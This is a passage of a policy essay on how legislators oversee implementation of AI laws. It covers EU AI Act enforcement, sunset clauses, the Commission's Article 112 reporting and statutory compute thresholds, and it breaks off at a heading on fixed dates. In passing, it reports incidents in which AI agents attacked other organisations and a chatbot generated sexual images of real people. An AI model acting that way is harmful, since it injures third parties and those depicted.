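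Those incidents were the attacks on other organisations by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. The AI Office found the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient and sent both requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting. Uuk writes that the Commission followed up in November by asking how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. By 6 December it was assessing the replies, and Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that formal proceedings could begin that month. Faisal's *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that the decision might slip into January.

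Four months without a formal case is not unusual. The Commission also enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023. The Commission opened its first formal proceedings, against X, that December and imposed its first fine two years later. A similar pace would be a bigger problem for AI, because providers may replace a model several times in two years.

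Some MEPs want more, including Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper. In November they signed an open letter, also covered by Uuk, that calls on EU leaders to ensure full enforcement, including fines and removal from the market. The signatories point out that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about their own models, and they want the EU to be able to check those declarations.

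The 2026 amendments include one useful safeguard against inaction. A national authority can ask the AI Office to look into an AI system the Office supervises if it has good reason to suspect that the system breaks the law. The Office must reply within four months and give reasons if it decides not to act, so others have a written decision they can criticise. But the procedure covers AI systems such as chatbots, not the models underneath them, and MEPs cannot start it.

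### Questions, inquiries and the working group

The Treaty obliges the Commission to answer MEPs' questions, but an answer can be late or vague. Parliament can go further and set up a committee of inquiry to investigate whether someone has broken or badly administered EU law. A quarter of MEPs can request one, so starting an inquiry is easier than passing an objection.

The European Parliament set up a committee of inquiry in December 2015, after the Volkswagen emissions scandal. In 2017 the committee concluded that the Commission had known for years that diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory, and had not investigated whether manufacturers were using illegal software. A 2018 law allowed the Commission to test cars itself and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car. The Commission had proposed that law before the committee reported, so the inquiry probably added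 pressure to pass it but wasn't the source of the idea. The inquiry also came after millions of the diesel cars had been sold.

Parliament's working group on the AI Act can raise a problem much earlier because it follows the Act continuously, but it has no formal power over the Commission. This mattered in the dispute over the code, when even the group's co-chairs complained that Parliament had not been consulted on the final draft.

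### The budget

MEPs can withhold money from a body that neglects its duties. In October 2021 they called for freezing €90 million of the 2022 budget of Frontex, the EU's border agency, until it met several conditions, including recruiting the 20 fundamental rights monitors it still lacked out of the 40 required by law. Frontex had more than 40 by the end of 2022, two years late, though it was also under pressure from others.

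Threatening the AI Office's budget in the same way would make little sense if the complaint were that it enforces too little, because a cut would leave it with fewer inspectors. MEPs would do better to offer more money and tie it to particular posts. Torchio and Goodger recommend more technical staff. They compare the Office with the UK's AI Security Institute, which had 250 employees in 2025, about seven times as many as the AI Office's evaluation unit had when its powers began.

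Since July 2026 the Act has required that the AI Office receive "adequate resources". MEPs can cite this clause in budget negotiations, but it doesn't guarantee any money because it applies "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure". The amendments also let the Office recover the costs of its supervision from companies whose AI systems break the rules, but it has to find and prove the breach first.

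### The European Ombudsman

The European Ombudsman, whom Parliament elects, investigates maladministration by EU institutions. Anyone living in the EU can complain, directly or through an MEP, and the Ombudsman can also open an inquiry without a complaint. The findings do not bind the Commission.

In October 2024 the European Ombudsman found maladministration in how the Commission handled applications to use dangerous chemicals. The Commission had three months to prepare each draft decision but took more than 14 on average. Companies could often keep using the chemicals while they waited, so the delay left people less protected. A similar inquiry could document late AI guidelines or providers' privileged access to a draft code. It would be less useful against a lenient code drafted openly and on time, because the Ombudsman reviews administration and generally leaves policy choices to others.

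### Going to court

An action for annulment, like Austria's against the nuclear and gas act, is possible only if the Commission's act has legal effects. In 2018 the Court of Justice refused Belgium's request to review a Commission recommendation on online gambling because the recommendation was not binding. In 1997 the Court annulled a Commission communication on pension funds, at France's request, because the communication imposed new obligations. A guideline that is too strict is therefore easier to challenge than one that is too lenient, since a lenient guideline imposes no new obligations.

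A court action for failure to act is more promising when a statute sets a deadline. The applicant must first call on the Commission to act and give it two months to respond. In *Sweden v Commission* (T-521/14), Sweden sued because the Commission had missed a deadline of 13 December 2013 to adopt scientific criteria for identifying hormone-disrupting chemicals in biocides, products such as disinfectants and insect sprays. Parliament and the Council supported Sweden. The Commission replied that scientists had criticised its draft criteria and that it needed to study their economic impact first. In December 2015 the General Court ruled that the duty was clear and unconditional, and that nothing in the law made it depend on such a study.

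The Commission presented draft criteria in June 2016 and adopted them for biocides in September 2017, almost four years after the deadline. The judges could tell the Commission to act but not how strict the criteria should be. MEPs could influence the content of the related pesticide criteria because they had a veto, which they used in October 2017 to remove an exemption. If Parliament sued over late AI guidelines, it might get a text sooner, but it could not veto a weak one. It is also less certain that the courts would treat missing guidelines, which are not binding, like a missing delegated act.

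The delegated acts that limit duties for AI in products would fit the Swedish precedent best, and they also have a fixed deadline. But those who want strict rules would have no reason to sue over a delay, since the full duties apply until the Commission adopts the acts.

Failure to enforce is the hardest kind of inaction to challenge, because the AI Act allows the Commission to fine model providers but does not require it to. Parliament came closest to getting a ruling on this kind of inaction in October 2021, when it sued the Commission for not using a new law that lets the EU withhold money from governments that undermine the rule of law. The Commission began proceedings against Hungary in April 2022 and Parliament dropped the case, so the Court of Justice never ruled on whether it could have compelled the Commission to act. The lawsuit may have made the Commission act sooner, but the Commission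 had also been waiting for the Court to confirm that the law was valid, which it did in February 2022.

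## Do sunset clauses protect safety duties or expose them?

A sunset clause protects a safety duty when it ends the implementing body's power to loosen that duty, but exposes the duty when the duty itself expires. The clause sets a date on which a power, a rule or a whole statute lapses unless someone renews it. Objections and lawsuits need someone willing to act, whereas a sunset takes effect when nobody does anything.

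| What expires | What remains if nobody renews it | Who has to win a renewal |
|---|---|---|
| The power to make rules | The statute and the rules already made | The implementing body |
| A rule that loosens a duty | The full duty | Those who want a lighter duty |
| A rule that a duty needs in order to work | A duty that is hard to apply | Those who want the duty |
| The statute | No duty | Those who want the duty |

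The AI Act itself has no expiry date. Its only sunset of this kind applies to the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts.

### The first deadline falls in 2029

Under Article 97(2), which the Future of Life Institute reprints as amended, the Commission holds its delegated powers for five years at a time. It must report on them at least nine months before each period ends. The powers then continue for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes the extension at least three months before the end. The dates below may be off by a day.

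| Step | The twelve original powers | The two powers added in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Period begins | 1 August 2024 | 27 July 2026 |
| Commission's report due | 1 November 2028 | 27 October 2030 |
| Last day to oppose renewal | 1 May 2029 | 27 April 2031 |
| Period ends | 1 August 2029 | 27 July 2031 |
| End of the next period, if nobody opposes | 1 August 2034 | 27 July 2036 |

Automatic renewal favours the Commission, which needs no votes to keep its powers. Without automatic renewal, the Commission would have to propose a law extending them and get both chambers to pass it. In 2022 it proposed such a law to extend its powers under a regulation on engine emissions (European Economic and Social Committee, 2022). If 14 of the 27 governments wanted the AI Act powers to end, an extension law would fail, because it needs 15 governments in favour. Under Article 97, the same 14 would be six short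 of the 20 needed to oppose renewal, and the powers would run until 2034.

The European Parliament and the Council can each revoke a delegated power at any time, so the five-year limit adds little to their legal rights. It does give them a set date to reconsider the power and a report on it. It may also make it easier for MEPs to end a power. The Treaty requires an absolute majority of MEPs for objections and revocations but does not mention renewals, so a majority of the votes cast might be enough to block one.

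The next European elections are due in June 2029, so MEPs will have to decide on the twelve original powers in the last weeks of their term. If they do nothing, the Commission keeps those powers for almost all of the next Parliament's term, and the new MEPs could end them sooner only by revoking them.

There seems to be no known case of Parliament or the Council opposing a renewal or revoking a power under any EU law, though one may exist in some technical field. Parliament's rules include a procedure for revocation, as Parltrack records, so a more likely reason for the lack of cases is that ending a power also stops measures MEPs want, such as adding a dangerous new use to the high-risk list. Article 97 also leaves unclear whether Parliament or the Council can oppose renewal of one power and accept it for the rest.

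MEPs have nevertheless fought for the five-year limit. When the EU moved many older laws to the system of delegated acts, the Commission proposed powers of indefinite length. One MEP proposed replacing these with five-year powers that renew automatically (Parltrack, *165 Amendments of Nicola CAPUTO*). The Council of the European Union calls this "Option 2" in the institutions' standard wording. Parliament passed the law with five-year powers in April 2019, by 546 votes to 26 (European Parliament, *Adapting a number of legal acts to Articles 290 and 291 TFEU*, 2019). The Commission responded that it would decide how to meet its duty to report, and might cover several laws in one document.

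The European Commission has not always reported on time. Its report on its powers under the EU's pesticides directive was due by 26 October 2023 but has a 2024 document number (European Commission, 2024). The delay left Parliament and the Council at most four of the six months they should have had between receiving the report and the deadline for opposing renewal of those powers.

The Commission can also cite its own slowness as a reason to renew its powers. In April 2023, it asked to keep all its powers under the Renewable Energy Directive because it had not yet adopted all the acts they were meant for (Agence Europe, 2023). It could make the same argument in 2028 about the AI Act powers it has not used.

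The same clause will be tested earlier in the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms. The powers under that Act run from 1 November 2022, according to Prighter's *Chapter 6*, and Parliament and the Council have until about 1 August 2027 to oppose their renewal.

Expiry comes too late to matter much for the power most likely to loosen duties. The acts that limit duties for AI in products are due almost four years before that power first comes up for renewal. Acts already in force remain valid if the power is revoked, and presumably also if it expires. Legislators who wanted a sunset to control these exemptions would have to put an expiry date on the exemptions themselves, not just on the power. If the exemption for lifts lapsed after three years, for example, the Commission would have to show again that lift safety law protects people equally well in order to renew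 it.

### Rules that lapse

EU law already sets time limits on some rules. In urgent cases, if the statute allows it, the Commission may adopt an implementing act before the committee of member states has seen it. Unless the statute provides otherwise, such an act applies for at most six months, according to the Council of the EU, so it can't become permanent merely because nobody revisits it.

Some American states go further by making agency rules expire unless the legislature extends them. In Colorado, which has its own AI law, new rules expire on 15 May of the following year. The legislature's lawyers first check whether each rule stays within the statute, and an annual bill extends those that do. An agency that has read an unauthorised exemption into a statute therefore needs a legislative majority to keep it, whereas under the EU's system the exemption's opponents need the majority.

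Rule expiry can instead favour the executive, as it did in Idaho. The state's agency rules used to lapse every year unless the legislature renewed them. In 2019 the two chambers disagreed over the procedure and adjourned without passing the renewal, so about 8,200 pages of rules were due to expire on 1 July. Governor Brad Little's administration readopted most of them as temporary rules and let others expire, which in an ordinary year would have required agencies to repeal the unwanted rules one by one. Little, who wanted less regulation, used the lapse to speed up a programme that had cut or simplified about three quarters of the state's rules by the end of the year.

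If a legislature makes safety rules expire unless the implementing body readopts them, that body can drop a protection by doing nothing. Expiry is safer for exemptions than for the rules that put a safety duty into effect.

### The case for temporary statutes

The argument for putting an expiry date on a whole AI statute is that legislators will understand the technology better in a few years. Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007) makes this argument for new risks in general. People tend to overestimate dangers that are recent and vivid, such as a terrorist attack, and politicians come under pressure to respond before they know much. A temporary law lets them respond at once and decide later whether to keep it. Lobbyists also have more reason to be honest, because legislators who catch them misleading Congress can punish them at the next renewal.

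Sunset clauses involve the usual trade-off between bureaucratic and coalitional drift. Gersen notes that an agency whose programme needs renewal has to keep legislators satisfied, but that renewal also guarantees a later majority a chance to change the policy.

A sunset clause can greatly increase the risk that a later majority ends a safety duty. Suppose that, when the sunset date arrives, the House, the Senate and the president are each 70% likely to favour the duty, independently of one another. A permanent statute survives unless all three want to repeal it, so its chance of survival is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. A statute that expires survives only if all three want to renew it, which has a chance of 0.7³, or about 34%. If the three always agreed, both figures would be 70%, so the gap comes from disagreement among them, which is common in Washington. The example leaves out vetoes that Congress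 overrides and compromises that keep part of the law.

Gersen's article is mainly theoretical, with historical examples and a case study of laws passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The examples give mixed support to the claim that legislators use what they have learned. Congress kept a tax credit for hiring certain workers despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on hiring. Yet in 1986 it thoroughly revised the toxic waste cleanup law, which was up for renewal, and in 1992 it let a tax break for employer-provided legal services expire. Kysar (2011) is more sceptical and argues in *Lasting Legislation* that sunsets do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

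A sunset clause can also distort the evidence legislators use to decide whether to renew a law. Gersen points out that companies may make too little effort to adapt to a costly requirement if they expect it to lapse. An AI company facing a three-year testing duty might hire contractors instead of building a permanent safety team. The tests would then find fewer problems, and legislators might conclude that the duty did not work and let it expire.

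The legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás, whose book on the subject appeared in 2014, distinguishes sunset clauses from experimental laws. She defends both against the complaint that temporary law leaves people unsure of their obligations, provided that legislators set clear criteria for evaluation in advance. An experimental law applies for a limited time to only some people or places, so that evaluators can compare them with the rest. That comparison would be hard to arrange for the largest AI models, because few companies make them and each sells the same model everywhere.

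### What state reviews achieved

Many American states passed general sunset laws in the late 1970s. These laws put expiry dates on agencies and licensing boards, usually with a review by legislative staff or auditors before each renewal. According to Gersen, they soon fell out of favour because the reviews took a lot of work and brought few clear benefits. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi thought states had abolished only trivial regulations.

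The Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States*, a summary of a 2015 study from George Mason University, is more favourable. The study compares several explanations for why legislatures hold sunset reviews and concludes that the reviews serve best as a bargaining tool. State legislators often work part-time and know less than the executive. A review gives them influence over what an agency does, even if they never close the agency.

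The two accounts are compatible if reviews work mainly as a threat, like the European Parliament's veto. But legislators can use their influence over an agency to make it stricter or more lenient, or to get something unrelated. In 2017 the lieutenant governor of Texas, Dan Patrick, held back a routine bill to keep the state's medical board and several other agencies in existence. He wanted to force a special session on property taxes and on which toilets transgender people could use. The agencies survived, but the dispute had nothing to do with how well they protected patients.

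### Who fights for renewal?

Congress banned certain assault weapons for ten years in 1994, and the ban lapsed in September 2004. The National Rifle Association lobbied against an extension in an election year, according to press coverage cited by Gersen. Its allies only had to prevent a renewal, not pass a repeal. Many of the 2017 tax cuts were due to expire at the end of 2025, but millions of taxpayers would have noticed, and Congress made most of the expiring cuts permanent in July 2025.

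AI safety duties resemble the weapons ban more than the tax cuts. The companies that pay for them are few, rich and well informed, while the people they save from an accident never learn that they were saved. A serious accident shortly before the renewal date could reverse this, but legislators cannot plan for one.

Organised opposition does not always win, though. Congress renewed the temporary parts of the Voting Rights Act, which protected minority voters in places with a history of discrimination, in 1970, 1975, 1982 and 2006. The last renewal passed the Senate by 98 votes to none. But a renewal may involve little review. In 2006 Congress kept a formula for choosing those places that was based on voting data from the 1960s and early 1970s, and the Supreme Court struck it down in 2013 for being out of date.

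A statute can also lapse even when most legislators support it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. It expired on 30 September 2025, during a budget dispute, and Congress revived it about six weeks later, but only for a short period. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) attributes the lack of a longer renewal partly to political objections to the federal cybersecurity agency.

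Some legislators accept these risks because they expect a sunset to win over opponents. In *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, Underhill and Ayres (2022) cite a study of the 2007–2008 Congress suggesting that bills with sunsets are more likely to pass. In their own experiment, 1,639 American adults each read about one proposed law on drug overdoses or the health of Medicaid patients. The law was liberal, conservative or neutral, and had no sunset, an ordinary sunset, or one that depended on an evaluation.

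In a late 2019 study of members of the public reading about hypothetical laws, sunset clauses did not raise support overall. They made liberals more willing to accept conservative laws but did not make conservatives more willing to accept liberal ones. Legislators bargaining over a real bill might behave differently. Still, supporters of an AI safety law who offer an expiry date should make sure they get votes in return.

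### An American AI bill with two sunsets

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* is a June 2026 discussion draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would preempt, or block, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but not laws on how people use them. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the preemption would last three years. The Cato Institute notes that the provisions on CAISI, the federal centre for AI standards, would also expire after three years. CAISI would brief Congress on the catastrophic risks and serious incidents that companies report, and identify gaps in its own legal powers.

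The two sunsets would have opposite effects. Once preemption expired, states could again regulate how companies develop models, which would help those who want strict state laws. Congress would lose its briefings when the CAISI provisions expired, and companies might face less scrutiny.

Setting the same expiry date for CAISI's provisions and the preemption of state AI laws could protect CAISI. If only CAISI's provisions expired, a company that disliked scrutiny could wait for them to lapse. But companies that fear a patchwork of state laws would want Congress to renew preemption, and CAISI's supporters could demand that Congress renew CAISI's provisions in exchange. They would lose this leverage if Congress first extended preemption in a separate bill.

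Three years may also be too short to learn much. In July the same two sponsors introduced the draft's provisions on audits and transparency reports as a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give the largest developers up to a year to hire an outside assessor, starting when the government licensed the first suitable one. The assessor would then report at least every six months.

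If such a scheme lasted three years and the government took one year to issue the first licence, a developer that used the full year allowed to hire an assessor would have one year of assessments left. Its first report could arrive six months before the law expired and its second on the last day, so Congress would have to decide on renewal with one report from each such company. If the scheme lasted six years with the same delays, Congress could have seven reports from each.

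## Do reporting duties reveal weakening in time?

The AI Act's reporting duties have so far not revealed weakening in time. The Commission delivered its first yearly report more than nine months late and identified only one gap in the law, which MEPs and governments were already negotiating to close. The reports that must cover staffing, fines and enforcement are not due until August 2028 or later.

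A reporting duty requires the implementing body to tell the legislature at set times how a law is working. That body knows much that legislators don't, such as how many complaints it has shelved. Under the AI Act, this gap in knowledge is growing. According to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI nudifier apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026), an EU spokesperson promised that the AI Office would have "unique access" to providers' internal safety practices. MEPs have no such access. A report helps legislators only if it arrives while they can still act, is specific enough to show what has gone wrong, and is read.

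### Patrols and alarms

Reporting is a form of police patrol, in the sense introduced earlier, that takes legislators little effort because the implementing body does most of the checking. Scholars commonly accused Congress of neglecting oversight when McCubbins and Schwartz coined the term in 1984. McCubbins and Schwartz replied that these critics had looked only for patrols, while members of Congress sensibly preferred fire alarms. Patrols can inspect only a sample of conduct and spend most of their time on conduct that breaks no rule, whereas fire alarms rely on complaints from people who care about a particular violation.

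This argument works only if people notice when a law fails them. A woman whose photograph an app has turned into a fake nude may well find out, but a job applicant rejected by software that nobody supervises probably won't. Nobody outside the AI Office can see how carefully its staff read a provider's safety report. In such cases, legislators need routine checks that don't depend on complaints.

### What the Commission must report

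The European Commission's *Article 112*, an online copy of the provision, contains the following duties.

| First due | Repeated | What the Commission must assess |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Every year | Whether to change the list of prohibited practices or the list of high-risk uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Every four years | Whether to add new areas to the high-risk list, extend the transparency duties or improve supervision |
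| 2 August 2028 | No | Whether the AI Office works well and has enough powers and resources |
| 2 August 2028 | Every four years | Progress on standards for energy-efficient general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2028 | Every three years | The effect of voluntary codes of conduct for systems that are not high-risk |
| 2 August 2029 | Every four years | The whole Act, including whether the EU needs a new agency to enforce it |
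| 2 August 2031 | No | Enforcement in the first years |

The duty to make the yearly assessment lasts only as long as the Commission's delegated powers, so it would end if Parliament or the Council ended those powers in 2029.

The July 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk duties but left the reporting deadlines in Article 112 unchanged (Council of the European Union, 2026). When the reports are due in August 2028, most high-risk duties will have applied for eight months instead of the two years planned in 2024, and those for AI in regulated products will begin that same day. The Commission will therefore have little to report on supervision of high-risk systems, and the next report in that series is not due until 2032.

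Parliament and the Council have until about 1 May 2029 to oppose renewal of the Commission's original powers, three months before the evaluation of the whole Act is due. So they will have to rely on the 2028 reports and the Commission's separate report on those powers.

### The first yearly report

By December 2026, two of the yearly assessments had fallen due. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU AI Act’s first review of bans, high-risk uses expected in fall*, reported that in June 2025 the Commission postponed the first from August to the autumn because it was busy with the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission missed the autumn too, and its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) is dated 20 May 2026. In that report it acknowledged that the next assessment was due in 2026, but it appears not to have published one by early December.

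For evidence, the Commission asked governments, most of which saw no need to change either list so soon, and held a public consultation that drew 547 responses. It also reviewed 3,791 incidents from an OECD database compiled largely from press reports. Almost half fell outside the Act or under other EU laws, and the Commission examined about 30% of all the incidents more closely.

The Commission proposed no change to the high-risk list and thought it was too early to judge the prohibitions as a whole. It found a potential gap, however, because the prohibitions did not cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without consent. It marked other uses for monitoring, including chatbots that offer therapy, AI companions, debt collection software and AI-assisted scams. One government had suggested banning AI systems intended to develop malware, but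 the Commission thought existing laws were probably sufficient and said it would keep watching.

The finding on sexual images was correct, but legislators didn't need the report to learn about the problem. In January 2026, after Grok, the AI model on the platform X, produced sexual images of real people, 57 MEPs from across the political spectrum called for a ban, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026). Virkkunen was not persuaded at first. Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes* reports that she answered four MEPs by pointing to existing laws such as the Digital Services Act. France and Spain still got a ban into the Council's draft negotiating position, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council includes ban on AI*.

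By March the Commission had conceded the legal point in a letter to the MEP Sergey Lagodinsky, according to *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Negotiators agreed on the ban in May, the same month the report came out. Fire-alarm oversight worked in this case, while the report, a form of police-patrol oversight, was late. If the report had come out on time in August 2025, it might have alerted legislators five months before the scandal, since the Commission's incident data already contained such cases.

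Those data ended on 31 May 2025, so they were almost a year old when Parliament and the Council received the report. If the reports due in August 2028 have a similar lag, their data will end in August 2027, four months before any of the high-risk duties apply.

The average time until a weakening can appear in a report is

D = T/2 + L

Here T is the interval between reports and L is the time from the end of the data to publication. The formula assumes that weakening is equally likely to begin at any point between two reports, and that the next report covers it. With a one-year lag, D is 18 months if reports are yearly and three years if they come every four years. If the Commission kept the yearly cycle but published two months after its data ended, D would fall to eight months.

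The yearly report also covers only whether the two lists should change, which is mostly a question about the legislators' own text. The Commission could read the Act leniently, miss its deadlines and inspect nobody, and the report would not have to mention it. MEPs have learned about such things in other ways. The internal note in which the Commission "de-prioritised" some AI Act measures became known because MLex saw it, LexisNexis reports. In EDRi's *The European Commission and Member States must keep AI Act national implementation* (2025), an open letter written seven weeks after the deadline to appoint supervisory authorities, 31 civil society groups complained that governments were missing it. The first report that must cover these authorities' resources is due three years after that deadline.

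### Many review clauses, no count of late reports

EU legislators very often require reports on the laws they pass. *Review clauses in EU legislation* (Hahnkamper-Vandenbulcke, 2024) lists every clause requiring a review, evaluation or report in laws passed between January 2022 and September 2024. It is the ninth edition of a check-list that the European Parliamentary Research Service has kept since 2014, and the latest listed in the service's *Scrutiny Toolbox*. Of 240 laws passed by the ordinary procedure, 178 (74%) contained such a clause, a record share. The Commission must review or evaluate 150 of those laws, while the other 28 require only lighter work such as monitoring.

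The check-list shows which reports committees should expect but not whether the Commission delivered them, so it cannot be used to count late or missing reports. Hahnkamper-Vandenbulcke notes that this also makes it impossible to tell whether a clause's wording affects delivery. A fixed date may work better than a phrase like "regularly", but Article 112 shows that a deadline alone is not enough. Parliament could test the effect of wording by adding a delivery date to each entry in its list.

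The same study shows a conflict between reporting early and reporting with enough evidence. Forty of the 150 laws call for a first review after only two years. The Commission recommends allowing three or four years to collect data, and advises against evaluating a law more often than every five to eight years. Its first AI Act report gives some support to this advice, since the Commission and the governments repeatedly said they had too little experience to judge. But legislators who waited five years for a sound evaluation would learn of a weakening long after companies had adapted to it.

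### Reports to the US Congress

Congress has asked for so many reports that it struggles to keep track of them. In 2014 the *Washington Post* journalist David Fahrenthold found that Congress was expecting 4,291 reports that year from 466 agencies and non-profit organisations, and that many went unread. Agencies had proposed dropping or merging more than 300 of them, and Congress abolished a few dozen later that year. A long list of unread reports makes it easier for an agency to skip one that matters.

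Important reports can be years late. A 2007 law that greatly increased the use of biofuels required the Environmental Protection Agency to report every three years on the environmental effects. The first report came a year late. The second was due at the end of 2013, but the agency published it in June 2018, almost two years after its inspector general noted that it was missing. A study of whether the extra biofuel made air quality worse was due in 2009 but appeared in 2020, after the Sierra Club, an environmental group, had gone to court. The agency kept setting biofuel quotas while these reports were overdue.

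Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) looked for public evidence that agencies had met 45 requirements in two executive orders and the AI in Government Act of 2020, and found it for fewer than 40% of them. Nearly half of the agencies they examined, including some that demonstrably used machine learning, had not published the required list of their AI uses. Agencies may have met more of the 45 requirements without publishing proof, but a legislator relying on public documents could not have known that.

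There is little evidence on whether having to report changes what an agency does. The effect would be hard to measure, because Congress tends to demand reports from agencies it already distrusts. Simply comparing agencies that must report with those that need not could make reporting seem to cause problems that were already there. The American evidence shows that agencies often neglect reporting duties, but not how much difference the reports make when agencies do submit them.

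### When the Commission reports on itself

Under Article 112 the Commission uses a method that its own AI Office developed to assess a law that it largely implements itself. The May 2026 report shows some of the problems with this. The Commission counted people who skipped the question about the two lists as satisfied with them. It described groups of incidents as "considerable" or "substantial" instead of giving exact shares, and said the database entries were too brief to classify precisely. It also said that it could not fully assess some uses because its own guidelines on high-risk systems were delayed.

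The Commission may still report some problems frankly. For example, it has good reason to tell Parliament that the AI Office needs more staff, and it may do so in the 2028 report on the Office. It has much less reason to admit that it interpreted a duty too leniently. The one gap it acknowledged in May was in the text that Parliament and the Council had written, not in its own work.

Article 112 also requires more information about member states than about the Commission. The four-yearly report must cover the resources of national authorities and the fines that member states impose. No paragraph requires figures on the inspections carried out by the Commission's AI Office, the fines it imposes or the complaints it leaves unanswered.

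An amendment could require the Office to publish a short table every six months with the number of staff in post, incident reports received, models evaluated, complaints closed without action and legal deadlines missed. These figures could appear within weeks because they need no long review. They would be harder to present favourably than a general assessment, although the Office could raise its count of model evaluations by making each one shallower.

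Outside evaluators can check the figures. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits US agencies for Congress, examined the lists of AI uses that 20 agencies had submitted and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of them. In 2018 the European Court of Auditors assessed how the European Commission reviews existing laws. According to *About ex-post review of legislation and better regulation*, the auditors thought the Commission's formal evaluations were well managed but found weaknesses in its other reviews. The yearly AI Act report is probably one of these other reviews. MEPs can suggest an audit of the AI Office but cannot order one. To judge whether the Office had been too lenient, the auditors would also need access to companies' confidential safety documents.

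Publishing a report lets others use its findings to raise an alarm. For example, a civil society group that knew how many complaints the AI Office had closed could ask the complainants what had happened. Article 112 expressly requires publication only for the evaluation of the whole Act and the report on energy-efficient models, though the Commission published the May report anyway. In the United States, a law passed in December 2022 requires agencies that report to Congress to submit most of those reports to a public website too.

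None of these measures helps if the report doesn't come, and the AI Act sets no penalty for that. Parliament could sue the Commission for failing to act, but when Sweden did so over hormone-disrupting chemicals, the judgment came two years after the missed deadline. The US Congress sometimes withholds money. In December 2025 it froze a quarter of the defence secretary's travel budget until the Pentagon handed over certain overdue reports and videos of military strikes. The EU could similarly suspend the Commission's power to loosen duties whenever a report was more than three months late. The full duties would continue to apply, so the delay would hurt only the Commission and the companies hoping for relief.

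## Does detailed drafting leave less room for weakening?

Detailed drafting leaves the implementing body less to decide, so a duty with a number or a date is probably harder to weaken. Researchers have shown when legislators write detailed laws, but have seldom tested whether detailed duties survive implementation better than vague ones. Detail also has a serious drawback in AI laws, because a precise number can stop protecting people even if the text of the law stays the same.

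### How researchers measure discretion

Discretion is the room a statute leaves to those who carry it out. To measure it, Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *Delegating Powers*, coded 257 important American laws passed since the Second World War. For each law they counted the major provisions and worked out what share of them handed policy decisions to the executive. The Tax Reform Act of 1969 had 136 major provisions, only three of which did so, or about 2%. They then adjusted for constraints such as time limits and reporting duties:

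discretion = r × (1 − c)

Here r is the share of provisions that delegate, and c is the share of possible kinds of constraint that the law contains. A law that delegates in 40% of its provisions and contains half of the possible kinds of constraint scores 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

Epstein and O'Halloran found that Congress delegates less and constrains more when the president's party does not control it. Delegation also depends on the subject. Congress writes tax law in great detail because tax breaks win political support, but it readily delegates airline safety, where legislators get no credit for preventing crashes and are blamed when one happens. AI safety is similarly technical and thankless, so on this theory legislators will tend to delegate much of it.

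John Huber and Charles Shipan used a cruder measure in their 2002 book *Deliberate Discretion?*, the number of words in laws on the same subject. They compared laws on Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, across American states, and labour laws across parliamentary democracies. State Medicaid laws were longer where the legislature and the governor disagreed and where legislators had the resources to write longer laws, and shorter where legislators could later veto an agency's rules.

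However, the length of a provision is a poor guide to how strict it is. The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act added a paragraph to Article 6 under which AI used solely for purposes such as convenience or quality control does not count as a safety component. Under the next paragraph, such a system still counts if its failure would endanger health and safety. The article is now longer and more precise, but it may well cover fewer systems than before.

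Fabio Franchino applied the American method to 158 major European laws and counted the powers given to national administrations as well as to the Commission. The Commission received more discretion when governments could pass a law by qualified majority and carrying it out required general managerial skill. Governments kept more discretion for their own administrations when a law needed unanimity and carrying it out required specialised technical knowledge.

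All three projects explain why legislators write detailed laws, but not whether the detail prevents weakening. Comparing detailed laws with vague ones would not settle that either, because legislators write the most detail where they expect the executive to resist. Detailed duties might therefore be weakened as much as vague ones and still fare better than they would have without the detail.

Detailed drafting can also serve the interests of the people who ask for it. Epstein and O'Halloran describe a 1988 law that allowed a military base to be closed only if the closure would pay for itself within six years. A congressman had proposed the rule to save Fort Monroe, a base in Virginia. The base contained so much old refuse, including unexploded Confederate shells, that the savings from closing it would not have covered the cleanup for at least 25 years, so it stayed open. Similarly, a lobbyist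 who can get a favorable number into an AI statute does not need to persuade the regulator afterwards.

### Numbers in the statute

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". An official who thinks this definition covers too many companies cannot raise the threshold to 10^27 by interpreting the text differently.

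An agency can weaken a compute threshold by changing how compute is measured, but SB 53 sets part of the measurement method in the statute. Developers must count the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. Suppose a company spends 8 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the 10^26 threshold, so the model is covered. An agency free to count only the original run could have exempted the model. The EU's legislators also put a number in their statute, but they allowed the Commission to set measurement methods by delegated act.

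Even California's definition leaves a gap. Developers often train a small model on text that a larger one produced, and SB 53 does not say whether the computing power used to produce that text counts.

### Fixed dates

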